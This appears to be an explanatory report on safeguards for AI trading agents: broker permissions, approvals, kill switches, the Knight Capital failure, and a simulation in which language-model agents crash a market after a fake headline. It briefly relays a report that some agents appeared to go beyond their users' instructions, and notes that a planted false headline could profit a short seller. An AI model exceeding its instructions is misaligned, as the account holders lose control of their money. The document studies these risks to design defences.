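Robinhood also gives the agent its own funded account, and the agent can trade only there. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who gives an agent $500 to trade may therefore also show an AI company everything else they hold at Robinhood. Robinhood notes that the AI company's terms apply to the data once the company receives it, and that Robinhood does not supervise or audit outside agents. By contrast, Coinbase advertised that its isolated portfolios hide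 the customer's other holdings from the agent.

Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval of each trade by default. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have them. Those customers can tell the agent to ask before it trades, but that instruction is no more binding than a cap on order size written in a prompt.

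Neither Robinhood's product page nor Finder's review lists a cap per order or per day, so the money in the account is the main limit on losses. The agent cannot transfer crypto out, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a guide from June, listed no tool for transferring cash. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, although this may not cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. Finder reported about 200,000 of these accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 in trades per account.

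### Why Schwab and JPMorgan refuse outside agents

Some customers skip these arrangements and give an agent their password. The bank's systems then can't distinguish the agent from the customer. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the agent has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. It can do anything the customer can do online, including withdraw money.

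Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase both refuse to give outside agents access to client accounts. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on 14 October 2026 that the broker was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients, according to Pan, a reporter for The Epoch Times. Wurster cited control and liability, saying "We can't control it, the client can't control it", as quoted in Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*.

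Neither Schwab nor JPMorgan has ruled out AI tools altogether. Schwab is developing connections that would let an outside model read balances and do research but not move money. JPMorgan lets customers share balances through approved data services but not make payments through them. Wells Fargo, by contrast, allows agents at the customer's own risk.

There is little evidence of actual harm. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays a report by the news site Axios that some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, but Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab blocks major agents only ten to twenty times a week. That figure counts only the agents Schwab detects, and an agent with the right password may be hard to detect.

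Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone". Regardless of the banks' motives, an agent with the customer's password has no limits of its own.

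### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental trading agent a crypto wallet containing $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, also had its own X account. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that strangers then created a coin named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet, and that the agent began regularly sending small amounts of the coin to people who asked for help.

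One user asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent tried to send coins worth about $300 but sent its entire holding of the coin, over 52 million units with a market value of about $441,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers.

Pash later traced the error to a crash. After a restart, the agent still had its saved notes but had lost the conversation, including the record that it already held millions of coins. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all. A user quoted by the crypto news site ForkLog suggested instead that the agent tried to send 52,439 coins but got the units wrong by a factor of a thousand. Pash had access to the system, so the first account deserves more weight.

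Coinbase's tools ban transfers to outside addresses, and such a ban would have prevented the loss under either explanation. Coinbase's spend limits alone would not have helped, because they apply to orders and the agent made a gift. Funding the wallet separately was not enough either. Pash had put in $50,000, but outsiders could add to it, so the amount at risk grew without any decision by Pash.

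The ban would also have ended the agent's gifts, which were part of the experiment. Pash could have kept them by putting a few hundred dollars in a second wallet and letting the agent send coins only from there. A cap on the value of each transfer would also have worked, if software outside the agent calculated the value.

### What human approval catches

Requiring approval for each transfer would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde as well, because a person who saw a $441,000 payment in response to a request for about $300 would have had good reason to refuse it. Approval works best against mistakes like this, which are obvious from the order itself. In Coinbase's own tests, weaker models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of USDC, and the company recommends asking for confirmation before each order.

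Approval is more reliable when the broker asks for it than when the agent does. In the same tests, Claude showed a preview in the chat and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT created the order in one turn. A confirmation step left to the model can therefore disappear when the customer changes models. The agent cannot skip the step if the broker holds the order until the customer approves it in the broker's own app. The broker should also fill in the approval screen from the order it received, because an agent that is wrong about what it ordered will describe it wrongly.

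Human approval is less useful against false news, because a customer who has read the same invented headline as the agent may approve the sale at once. People also stop reading requests when they get too many, as the Citigroup trader did with the warnings in 2022. Approval also causes delays. If the customer is asleep when the agent tries to sell a falling share, the order waits until morning.

The number of orders also limits whether a customer can approve every trade. If each order takes 15 seconds to check, an agent that rebalances a portfolio once a month with 20 orders needs five minutes of the customer's time. An agent that sends ten orders a minute would need two and a half hours of checking for every hour it trades. Robinhood plans a feature that lets agents trade continuously or on a schedule, which will be hard to combine with approval of every trade.

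Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly said in the June speech that it would probably be unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything agents do. Breeden gave no figures, but pointed out that agents can chain actions together on their own and that finance is likely to run with more autonomy, scale and speed. Existing rules were not designed for this, and Breeden named consent to multiple transactions as an open problem for payments by agents.

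One alternative is to require approval only for the actions that could do the most damage. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a person should stay involved when money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK. A trading customer could also approve any order above $1,000, any first trade in a new type of product and any sale of an entire holding. The agent would handle smaller orders within its limits. Approving full sales would cover the orders that Coinbase's limits exempt, but the customer would have to respond quickly if the bad news turned out to be true.

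## Stopping an agent and dealing with what it leaves behind

A kill switch applies to everything an agent is doing, unlike limits and approvals, which mostly apply to one order at a time. Stopping an agent takes several steps and leaves its positions open.

### The steps of a stop

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Software or a person notices a problem | Nobody reads the alert, or the monitor lags behind the trades |
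| 2. Decide | A fixed rule or an authorised person orders the stop | Staff look for the cause first, or nobody knows who has the authority |
| 3. Block | Software refuses the agent's new orders | The agent has another route to the market |
| 4. Cancel | Software asks the exchange to withdraw unfilled orders | Some orders fill first, or the exchange is not accepting cancellations |
| 5. Confirm | The exchange reports what happened to each order | The firm treats its request as proof of cancellation |
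| 6. Reconcile | The firm compares its record of holdings with the broker's | The records differ, and nobody knows why |
| 7. Restart | An authorised person lets the agent trade again after a review | The fault is still there, or the block has lapsed |

Blocking has to come before cancelling. An agent that sees its orders disappear may simply send them again.

An order can fill before its cancellation reaches the exchange. Suppose the agent holds 300 of the manufacturer's shares and has an unfilled order to buy 150 more at $49.90. Someone triggers the kill switch during a dip in the price, and 90 shares fill before the cancellation arrives. The exchange can then cancel only the other 60. If the software records all 150 as cancelled, it will show 300 shares while the account holds 390. A person who sells 300 shares to close the position will leave 90 in the account, worth about $4,500.

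The switch also leaves some orders in place. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, a guide for users of its US futures exchanges, the block takes effect in under a second but the cancellations can take longer. The switch does not cancel waiting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, so a firm that uses it overnight has to check which orders could still fill in the morning. It also does not cancel "mass quotes", batches of buying and selling prices from professional dealers. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists the command to cancel all quotes among the messages that still get through, so dealers can withdraw these themselves.

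### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

The program, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues to fill them. It ran on eight servers, which still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped the child orders once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

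In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

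The first warnings came at about 8:01 on 1 August, when SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills, but SMARS did not receive that information.

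Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

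Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback, a common response to a bad update, restored a version that contained Power Peg, and further customer orders activated it on those servers too.

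SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At a constant rate, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million. The actual rate probably varied, since the failed repair brought in more servers partway through. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

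Knight's existing $2 million limit could have taken effect even sooner. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second on average, so the account would have reached its limit in about a second if it had started empty. Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' checks.

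### Where to put the switch

| Location | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Orders already sent, and other software with the same credential |
| The firm's order gateway | All orders that pass through the gateway | Orders that take another route |
| The broker or clearing firm | All the customer's orders through that firm | Accounts at other firms |
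| The exchange | Orders on that exchange | Orders on other exchanges |

Ending the agent's process is the easiest way to stop it, but the least complete. Its unfilled orders stay at the exchange, and an execution algorithm that is halfway through a large order may keep sending the remaining pieces. The agent's credential also still works, so trading can continue if a second copy is running or if a crash-recovery program restarts the first.

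Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers a pre-release version of its built-in agent, which employees tested. Under the agreement, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel any order Robinhood has already received. Testers could set up automations that ran as often as once a minute. With trade approvals off, an automation could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it.

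The agent may not be much help in cancelling the orders either. Robinhood's June guide for outside agents listed a tool for cancelling one order, but none for cancelling them all. An agent with 40 open orders would need to make 40 requests, and a customer who had already disconnected it would have to cancel them another way.

Revoking the agent's access can also take time. Many services give an agent a token, a temporary pass that it presents with each request. B2Broker's *Full-access safety*, a guide to connecting agents to the company's trading platform, warns that the broker has no switch to void a token the agent already holds. Revoking access in the account settings only stops the agent from getting a new one, so the guide advises customers to also disconnect the agent in the AI app. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes a similar gap in its own kill switch for agents,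 although its administrators can explicitly revoke existing tokens. If a token lasts another 15 minutes and the agent can send ten orders a minute, it could still send 150 orders.

Crypto.com's *Safety and Security* explains that the company's kill switch for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, disables the agent's key and cancels pending orders. A similar-looking button that replaces the key also disables the old one, but leaves pending orders in place. A customer can trigger the kill switch by typing "Stop all trading" to the agent or by deleting the key in the Crypto.com app. The app is safer if the agent is malfunctioning, because the typed command has to go through the agent.

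A professional firm can put the switch in its own order gateway, the software that all its outgoing orders pass through. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, found that many already ran their pre-trade checks there. The gateway has to come after any software that can create orders. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS but did not have enough checks on the orders SMARS sent out.

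A broker's switch still works when the customer's own systems have failed. FIA advises that a trader should not be able to override a stop imposed by the broker. An exchange's switch is closest to the orders, but Knight was trading on several venues, so a stop at one would have left it able to trade on the others.

The switch should also be narrow enough to stop one agent without stopping everything else. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes a switch that can stop one trading connection, all of a trading firm's connections, or every firm that a clearing firm guarantees. If a faulty agent shares a connection with a healthy one, even the narrowest option stops both. UK rules require a firm to know which algorithm sent each order, making it easier to identify the faulty agent's orders.

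### When the connection or the monitor fails

A stop command cannot get through a broken connection, so some exchanges cancel orders automatically when a trader's system stops sending messages. This feature, called cancel-on-disconnect, depends on heartbeats, short messages the system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still connected.

Exchanges have different rules for cancelling orders when a customer disconnects. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the exchange sends a test message if no message arrives for longer than the agreed interval. If another interval passes without a reply, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. It does not cancel them after a normal logout. According to Deribit's *Cancel on Disconnect*, which covers the crypto derivatives exchange's Starbase connection, even a normal logout triggers cancellation, but only of orders that the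 customer has tagged for it.

Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* covers the company's futures exchange. The crypto exchange Kraken uses a countdown, known as a dead man's switch, instead of heartbeats. The customer's software sets a timer and has to keep renewing it. If the timer runs out, Kraken cancels the customer's orders.

| Exchange | What triggers cancellation | Which orders it cancels |
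|---|---|---|
| CME | About two silent intervals | Orders for the day, but not those that stay open for longer |
| Cboe futures | Two silent intervals of at least 5 seconds each | All open orders, though longer-lasting ones only if the firm chooses |
| Deribit (Starbase) | About 5 seconds of silence, or any logout | Only tagged orders |
| Kraken | The timer runs out | All orders in the account |

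An exchange's cancel-on-disconnect function may not protect retail customers. The exchange monitors its connection to the broker, which stays up when one customer's agent disconnects. FIA notes that brokers typically cannot pass a customer's disconnection on to the exchange, so the customer has to contact the broker to cancel the orders.

Heartbeats also don't show whether the agent is making good decisions, because the connection software can keep sending them while the model is stuck or buying the same share in a loop. SMARS stayed connected throughout its 45 minutes of erroneous trading.

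A dead man's switch can cover this if the monitoring software controls the timer. Kraken recommends a 60-second timer that the customer renews every 15 to 30 seconds. The monitor could renew it only when the agent's losses, orders and data all look normal. If the monitor crashes, the renewals stop and Kraken cancels the open orders within a minute. Kraken's timer does not block new orders, however, so the firm's gateway needs its own timer to block them. A shorter timer limits the damage but makes false halts (stops when nothing was wrong) more likely, because a brief network delay can set it off.

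### Triggers for stopping one agent

The thresholds below are illustrations for the $100,000 account used earlier, which allows ten new orders a minute.

| Trigger | Example threshold | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $3,000 in a day | Bad decisions or a falling market |
| Order rate | Ten orders a minute for two minutes in a row | A loop |
| Rejected orders | Three in one minute | The agent keeps retrying a faulty order |
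| Stale data | No new price for 30 seconds in a busy share | A broken price feed |
| Mismatched records | Holdings or open orders differ from the broker's for 10 seconds | A missed message or an unknown source of orders |
| Silent monitor | No renewal for 60 seconds | The monitor has crashed |

A trigger based on rejected orders can act before any money is lost. In the earlier run of faulty orders, the pre-trade checks refused the first, second and fourth orders. A stop after three refusals would have cancelled the agent's only accepted order, for $7,485, because it had not yet filled. Without the stop, the agent's exposure reached about $59,000. However, this trigger may also stop an agent that is working correctly, since its orders may be refused too, for example when it tries to sell a falling share and the price band is out of date.

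The trigger for mismatched records needs a short delay, because the firm's and the broker's records differ briefly whenever a trade is being reported. According to the SEC's order, Knight lacked a similar check to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This check would have caught the fault even if no one had known about Power Peg.

Exchanges have their own triggers. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* describes a threshold at which the exchange logs out a connection for sending too many messages. The exchange then tries to cancel the orders of customers who use cancel-on-disconnect.

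These triggers should cause an automatic halt. A firm losing money at Knight's average rate would lose about $41 million in the four minutes that TradingAgents took to reach a decision.

### Who can stop an agent by hand

People still need a manual switch for problems that no threshold covers, such as an agent that trades normally on a false report. FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to use it. It also recommends that exchanges make firms register the staff who may use the exchange's switch, and that the system warn those staff of the consequences.

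It makes sense to let more people stop an agent than restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually costs less than an unnecessary delay in stopping. The agent can also have permission to stop itself. CME's system separates authority by level rather than by action, so an administrator at a trading firm can lift a stop that a colleague applied, but not one that the clearing firm applied.

Even a good kill switch can be useless if it is unclear who is responsible for it. In the FCA's review, some firms had not clearly defined who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls. At a retail broker, the customer may be the only person watching the agent, so an automatic trigger is more important when that customer is asleep or on a flight.

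FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests it may even be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade checks. Knight's systems had several checks for faulty orders, but these were inadequate because the error began at a point in the order flow after most of them.

### Leaving, hedging or selling the positions

A kill switch removes orders, but somebody then has to decide what to do with the positions. The PRA (2018) expects firms that trade algorithmically to specify in advance what happens to outstanding orders when they use the switch. A similar plan for positions would save time when staff are under pressure.

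Suppose the stopped agent holds $60,000 of shares in three manufacturers. The investor can leave them alone, which costs nothing immediately, but will lose $6,000 if the shares fall by 10%. This is reasonable if the account has no borrowed money and the investor is happy to own the shares. It is also the safest choice until the records match, because someone who does not know what the account holds may sell too much.

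Selling ends the risk, but it costs $600 if buyers are offering 1% less than the last price. In a sudden fall, the gap can be much wider. Selling automatically as soon as an agent stops can also push prices down further if many positions are sold this way at once.

A hedge can reduce losses while the investor sells a position that is too large to sell at once. If the account allows short selling, the investor could short $60,000 of a fund that tracks the whole market. If the market then falls by 10% and the manufacturers by 13%, the shares lose $7,800 and the hedge gains $6,000, for a net loss of $1,800. The hedge does not help if only the manufacturers fall, and it is another position that somebody has to watch.

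Knight's positions were partly hedged by accident, because its purchases exceeded its short sales by only about $350 million. A rise or fall in the whole market would therefore have had a fairly small net effect on Knight, but it still lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in combined purchases and short sales. Some of that loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

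### Half-finished trades and reduce-only mode

A stop can create new risk when it interrupts a pair of trades. Suppose an agent plans to buy $20,000 of one manufacturer's stock and sell short $20,000 of a rival's, because it expects the first to do better. The purchase fills, and the kill switch then cancels the short sale. If both stocks fall by 10%, the agent loses $2,000 that the short sale would have offset.

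The firm can complete the pair or reverse the first trade. Both require a record of which orders belong together, so the agent's software should attach this information to the orders when it sends them. Reversing is usually better if the agent's judgement is in doubt, because completing the pair relies on the agent's original plan.

Cancelling every order can also remove protection, such as stop-loss orders the agent placed to sell its shares if the price fell. FIA recommends that cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a trader's orders when the connection drops, be optional because cancelling orders can sometimes add to the trader's risk. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes a switch that always blocks new orders but lets the firm choose whether to cancel existing ones.

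An alternative to a full stop is a reduce-only mode, which accepts only orders that shrink a position. FIA's definition of a kill switch allows a version of this, in which traders can still send orders that reduce risk. A reduce-only mode would let the investor sell the manufacturer's shares and keep the stop-loss orders in place. In the interrupted pair, it would allow a sale that reverses the agent's purchase but block the short sale of the rival, because that opens a new position.

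A faulty agent could still sell everything in reduce-only mode, so it is safer to revoke its access completely and give the reduce-only permission to a person or a simple program. At CME, a firm could do this by stopping the agent's connection and keeping a separate one for its risk staff. A stop on the whole firm would block both connections, so the firm could not use either to sell its holdings.

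A full stop is better when the firm does not know what it holds, because it cannot tell which orders would reduce the position. A full stop also suits a small account with no borrowed money, where a few hours without trading will rarely do much harm.

### Restarting after a review

The PRA expects firms to require human intervention before trading restarts, and to name who can authorise it. The procedure should also list what to consider before stopping and restarting.

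Some blocks can end without anyone deciding to lift them. On Cboe's futures exchange, a block ends when the exchange's trade desk resets it or when the system restarts for the next trading session. If a firm relied on this block alone, its agent could start trading again before anyone had fixed the fault. At CME, a stop remains until someone lifts it at the level where it was applied, so if both the trading firm and the clearing firm have stopped a connection, both have to lift their stops.

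Safeguards may also need resetting. After Kraken's timer runs out, it stays off until the customer's software sets it again. On Deribit, the customer has to resubmit cancelled orders and tag each one for cancel-on-disconnect. An agent that resumes trading without these steps has less protection than before the stop.

A language-model agent also needs its memory and saved notes checked. If it stopped because of a false report, the report may still be in its notes and lead to the same trade again. Robinhood's employee-test terms say that the agent's memory influences its later actions and testers can ask to see and correct it. Missing information can do as much harm after a restart, as in the Lobstar Wilde transfer. The agent should therefore get its current positions and orders from the broker before making any decision.

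The review should also look beyond the immediate fault. In October 2011, ten months before SMARS failed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its controls could stop faulty orders from other systems.

After the review, the firm can restart with less at stake, for example with a $1,000 cap on each order and a person approving trades for the first day. Kraken's *API Traders* describes a similar precaution for its whole exchange. For a few minutes after an interruption, customers can cancel orders but no orders execute, which gives customers time to withdraw orders that no longer make sense at current prices.

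## Halting many agents at once

Suppose 400 people each hold 150 shares of the $50 manufacturer, and their agents all read a headline saying that the company is under investigation. Each agent places a $7,500 sell order, which passes the pre-trade checks and doesn't trigger that agent's kill switch. But together the agents are selling 60,000 shares, worth $3 million, within a few minutes. If there are too few buyers, the price falls sharply.

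Agents are more likely to sell together if they use the same language model, read the same news feed and take about as long to reason. Agents that use the same model tend to give the same answer to the same question, and 12 of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed use OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Agents that share a news feed get the question at about the same time, and if they also take about as long to reason, their orders arrive close together. One agent's sale also lowers the price that all the others read, so an agent that missed the headline may sell because of the fall.

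### The 2010 Flash Crash

Conventional algorithms have already taken part in a crash of this type. On 6 May 2010, during a large automated sale in the US, high-frequency traders passed the same holdings back and forth among themselves. As prices became more volatile, fewer traders were willing to buy, so each further sale had a larger effect on prices. The market fell about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, and recovered within the hour.

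Wang and Saxena describe this as a cascade in which participants responded correctly to the prices they saw, yet worsened a shock that none of them had caused alone. They built a simulated market to find out whether language-model agents could do the same.

### How the simulated market works

The market trades one asset for one hour, in steps of one second. The asset is always worth $100. Each second, its price changes as follows:

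price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The noise has a standard deviation of one cent. The price impact starts at $0.0004 per share, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The impact can rise to five times that level when prices have been volatile over the past minute, to imitate the shortage of buyers in 2010.

Value traders pull the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate for each dollar it is above. If someone sells 200 shares per second, the price falls until the value traders are buying 200 per second, which happens at $97.50. How far the price falls therefore depends mainly on how fast people sell, and less on the total.

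Each agent holds 300 shares for one investor and decides once every 240 seconds, the time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different moments. They trade with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured by showing market snapshots to three models. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order. All three models usually sold after a fake headline. When shown only a price fall, DeepSeek often sold losing positions, Gemini bought some of the dips, and OpenAI's Luna did nothing.

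One of three shocks starts at minute ten.

| Shock | What happens | Fall with no agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | A false report of an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of agents | 0.1% |
| Large sale | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| 2010-sized crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with up to 800 agents. They reused the same 50 sequences of random noise across settings, so differences between settings come from the agents or the controls rather than luck. They count a price drop to at least 5% below the asset's value as a flash crash.

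### Crashes with and without false news

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents reasoned. When their orders arrived, the price fell to about $91, and the value traders brought it back within minutes.

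Those 400 agents had about as many shares to sell as the large seller, who lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered it more because they sold faster. About 373 of them received the headline, and they sold about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 per second. Under the price rule, selling steadily at that rate would hold the price about $5.80 below its value. The deepest fall was larger, averaging 9.6%, probably because some of the 300-share orders arrived in clusters while volatility was raising the price impact.

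The agents' investors lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $1,560 each. An attacker who had sold the asset short before publishing the headline would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

Real hoaxes had similar effects. When 200 agents of any one model read the text of a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex, they crashed the market in 92% of runs. After two other hoaxes, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it every time, but Luna's agents held their shares.

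Agents can also cause a crash when there is no false news. DeepSeek agents turned the large sale into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents did so in 58% of runs with 600 agents. The 2010-sized crash was a fall of 9.2% without agents, 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800.

The results without a headline are less certain because the probabilities for each market state come from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the large sale into a crash in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the draw. For 800 Gemini agents, the range was 0% to 100%. The headline result is more certain because DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every answer. Wang and Saxena also had Luna make live decisions for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with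 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same rates as with the stored answers.

### What each control stopped

Wang and Saxena then gave every agent one or more of three controls:

- An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The trigger is a drop within 60 seconds of more than three standard deviations, measured from 60-second price changes in a calm market.
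- A loss limit stops an agent that has lost more than 3% of a full position, and a cap keeps each position at 300 shares or fewer.
- Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
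| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and position cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt worked against all three shocks because it responds to a falling price, whatever the cause. After the headline, the first few sales triggered it, and it then blocked the orders still on their way. It could not reduce the 2010-sized crash below 9.2%, because a seller outside the agents' control caused that part of the fall.

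The loss limit was less effective against the headline. Agents sold on the news before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed. In the 2010-sized crash, the price rule implies a fall of 3% within about 15 seconds, so the limit stopped most agents before their next decision. The large sale was slower, which probably gave some agents time to sell before they reached the limit.

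Corroboration stopped the agents from responding to the headline but had no effect when they were responding to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent, and it can fail if, for example, a second news outlet copies the first. When the check missed half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, and when it missed a quarter of 800, the market crashed in 80% to 100%. Both cases left about 200 agents acting on the headline, which is enough to cause a crash in most runs. With the automatic halt and loss limits also on, the market did not crash in any run, even when corroboration missed half of the agents.

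The same arithmetic suggests that automatic halts need wide adoption. Every agent in these runs had an automatic halt. In a real market, many agents might not have one, and halts on other agents would not block the orders of those without.

### Why selling at a loss is worse than halting

Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order, which sells the shares instead of leaving them in the account, at the same 3% threshold. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses of more than half the price. (The 450 are three shocks for three models, with 50 runs each.)

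The first stop-loss sales lowered the price, which triggered other agents' stop-losses and lowered it further. Under the price rule, 400 agents selling all their 120,000 shares in the same second would cut a $100 price by $48, even before volatility raised the impact. The automatic halt did not help, because the stop-loss sales ran on the broker's prices and bypassed it. With the halt on, the 2010-sized crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs.

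Real investors choose different thresholds, and many use no stop-loss, so a collapse this extreme is unlikely. But if a broker or software company gave every agent the same default stop-loss, the market would more closely resemble the simulation. A stop-loss order can still protect a single account, but halting thousands of similar accounts is safer than having them all sell.

### False halts

The automatic halt sometimes stopped agents when nothing was wrong. One agent's 300-share order moves the price by 12 cents, while random noise is about a cent per second, so a few ordinary trades in the same minute can look like a shock.

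| Agents in a calm hour | False halts at three standard deviations | False halts at five |
|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 400 Gemini agents | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 400 Luna agents | No trades to halt | No trades to halt |

With 2.4 ten-minute halts, the Gemini agents could be out of the market for 24 minutes of every hour. That matters little to an investor who rebalances monthly, but it would be a serious drawback for an agent that trades all day. The looser threshold reduces this downtime and still gives most of the protection. Combined with loss limits, it kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

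The position cap also had a drawback. With both controls on, Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. The cap equalled the 300 shares they started with, so they could not buy more. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored their trading to 9.8% and changed the falls under the loss limits by at most 0.1 points.

### Settings that weaken the result

Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents to test how much the crash after the fake headline depends on their assumptions. The table gives the share of runs that crashed. All the agents use DeepSeek except in the runs that mix models.

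| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13% to 17% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Twice the buying and selling by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
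| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't rule one out. Varied clocks had the largest effect because they spread the same sales over ten minutes instead of four. Real agents don't share a clock, so this version is probably closer to a real market than the standard one. With varied clocks, 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

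Mixing models did little after the headline because all three tend to sell on bad news. Giving agents different investor instructions helped more. Those that Wang and Saxena told to act for a buy-and-hold saver or a value investor often ignored the headline. But agents with a momentum trader's instructions sold when prices fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents with mixed instructions turned the large sale into a crash in every run, compared with no runs under a single set of instructions.

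Faster agents made the price shocks worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, prices fell 35.9% in the 2010-sized crash because the agents started selling sooner during the fall. A faster model therefore can't replace an automatic halt. Turning on the halt and loss limits brought the fall back to 9.2%.

### From the simulation to a real market

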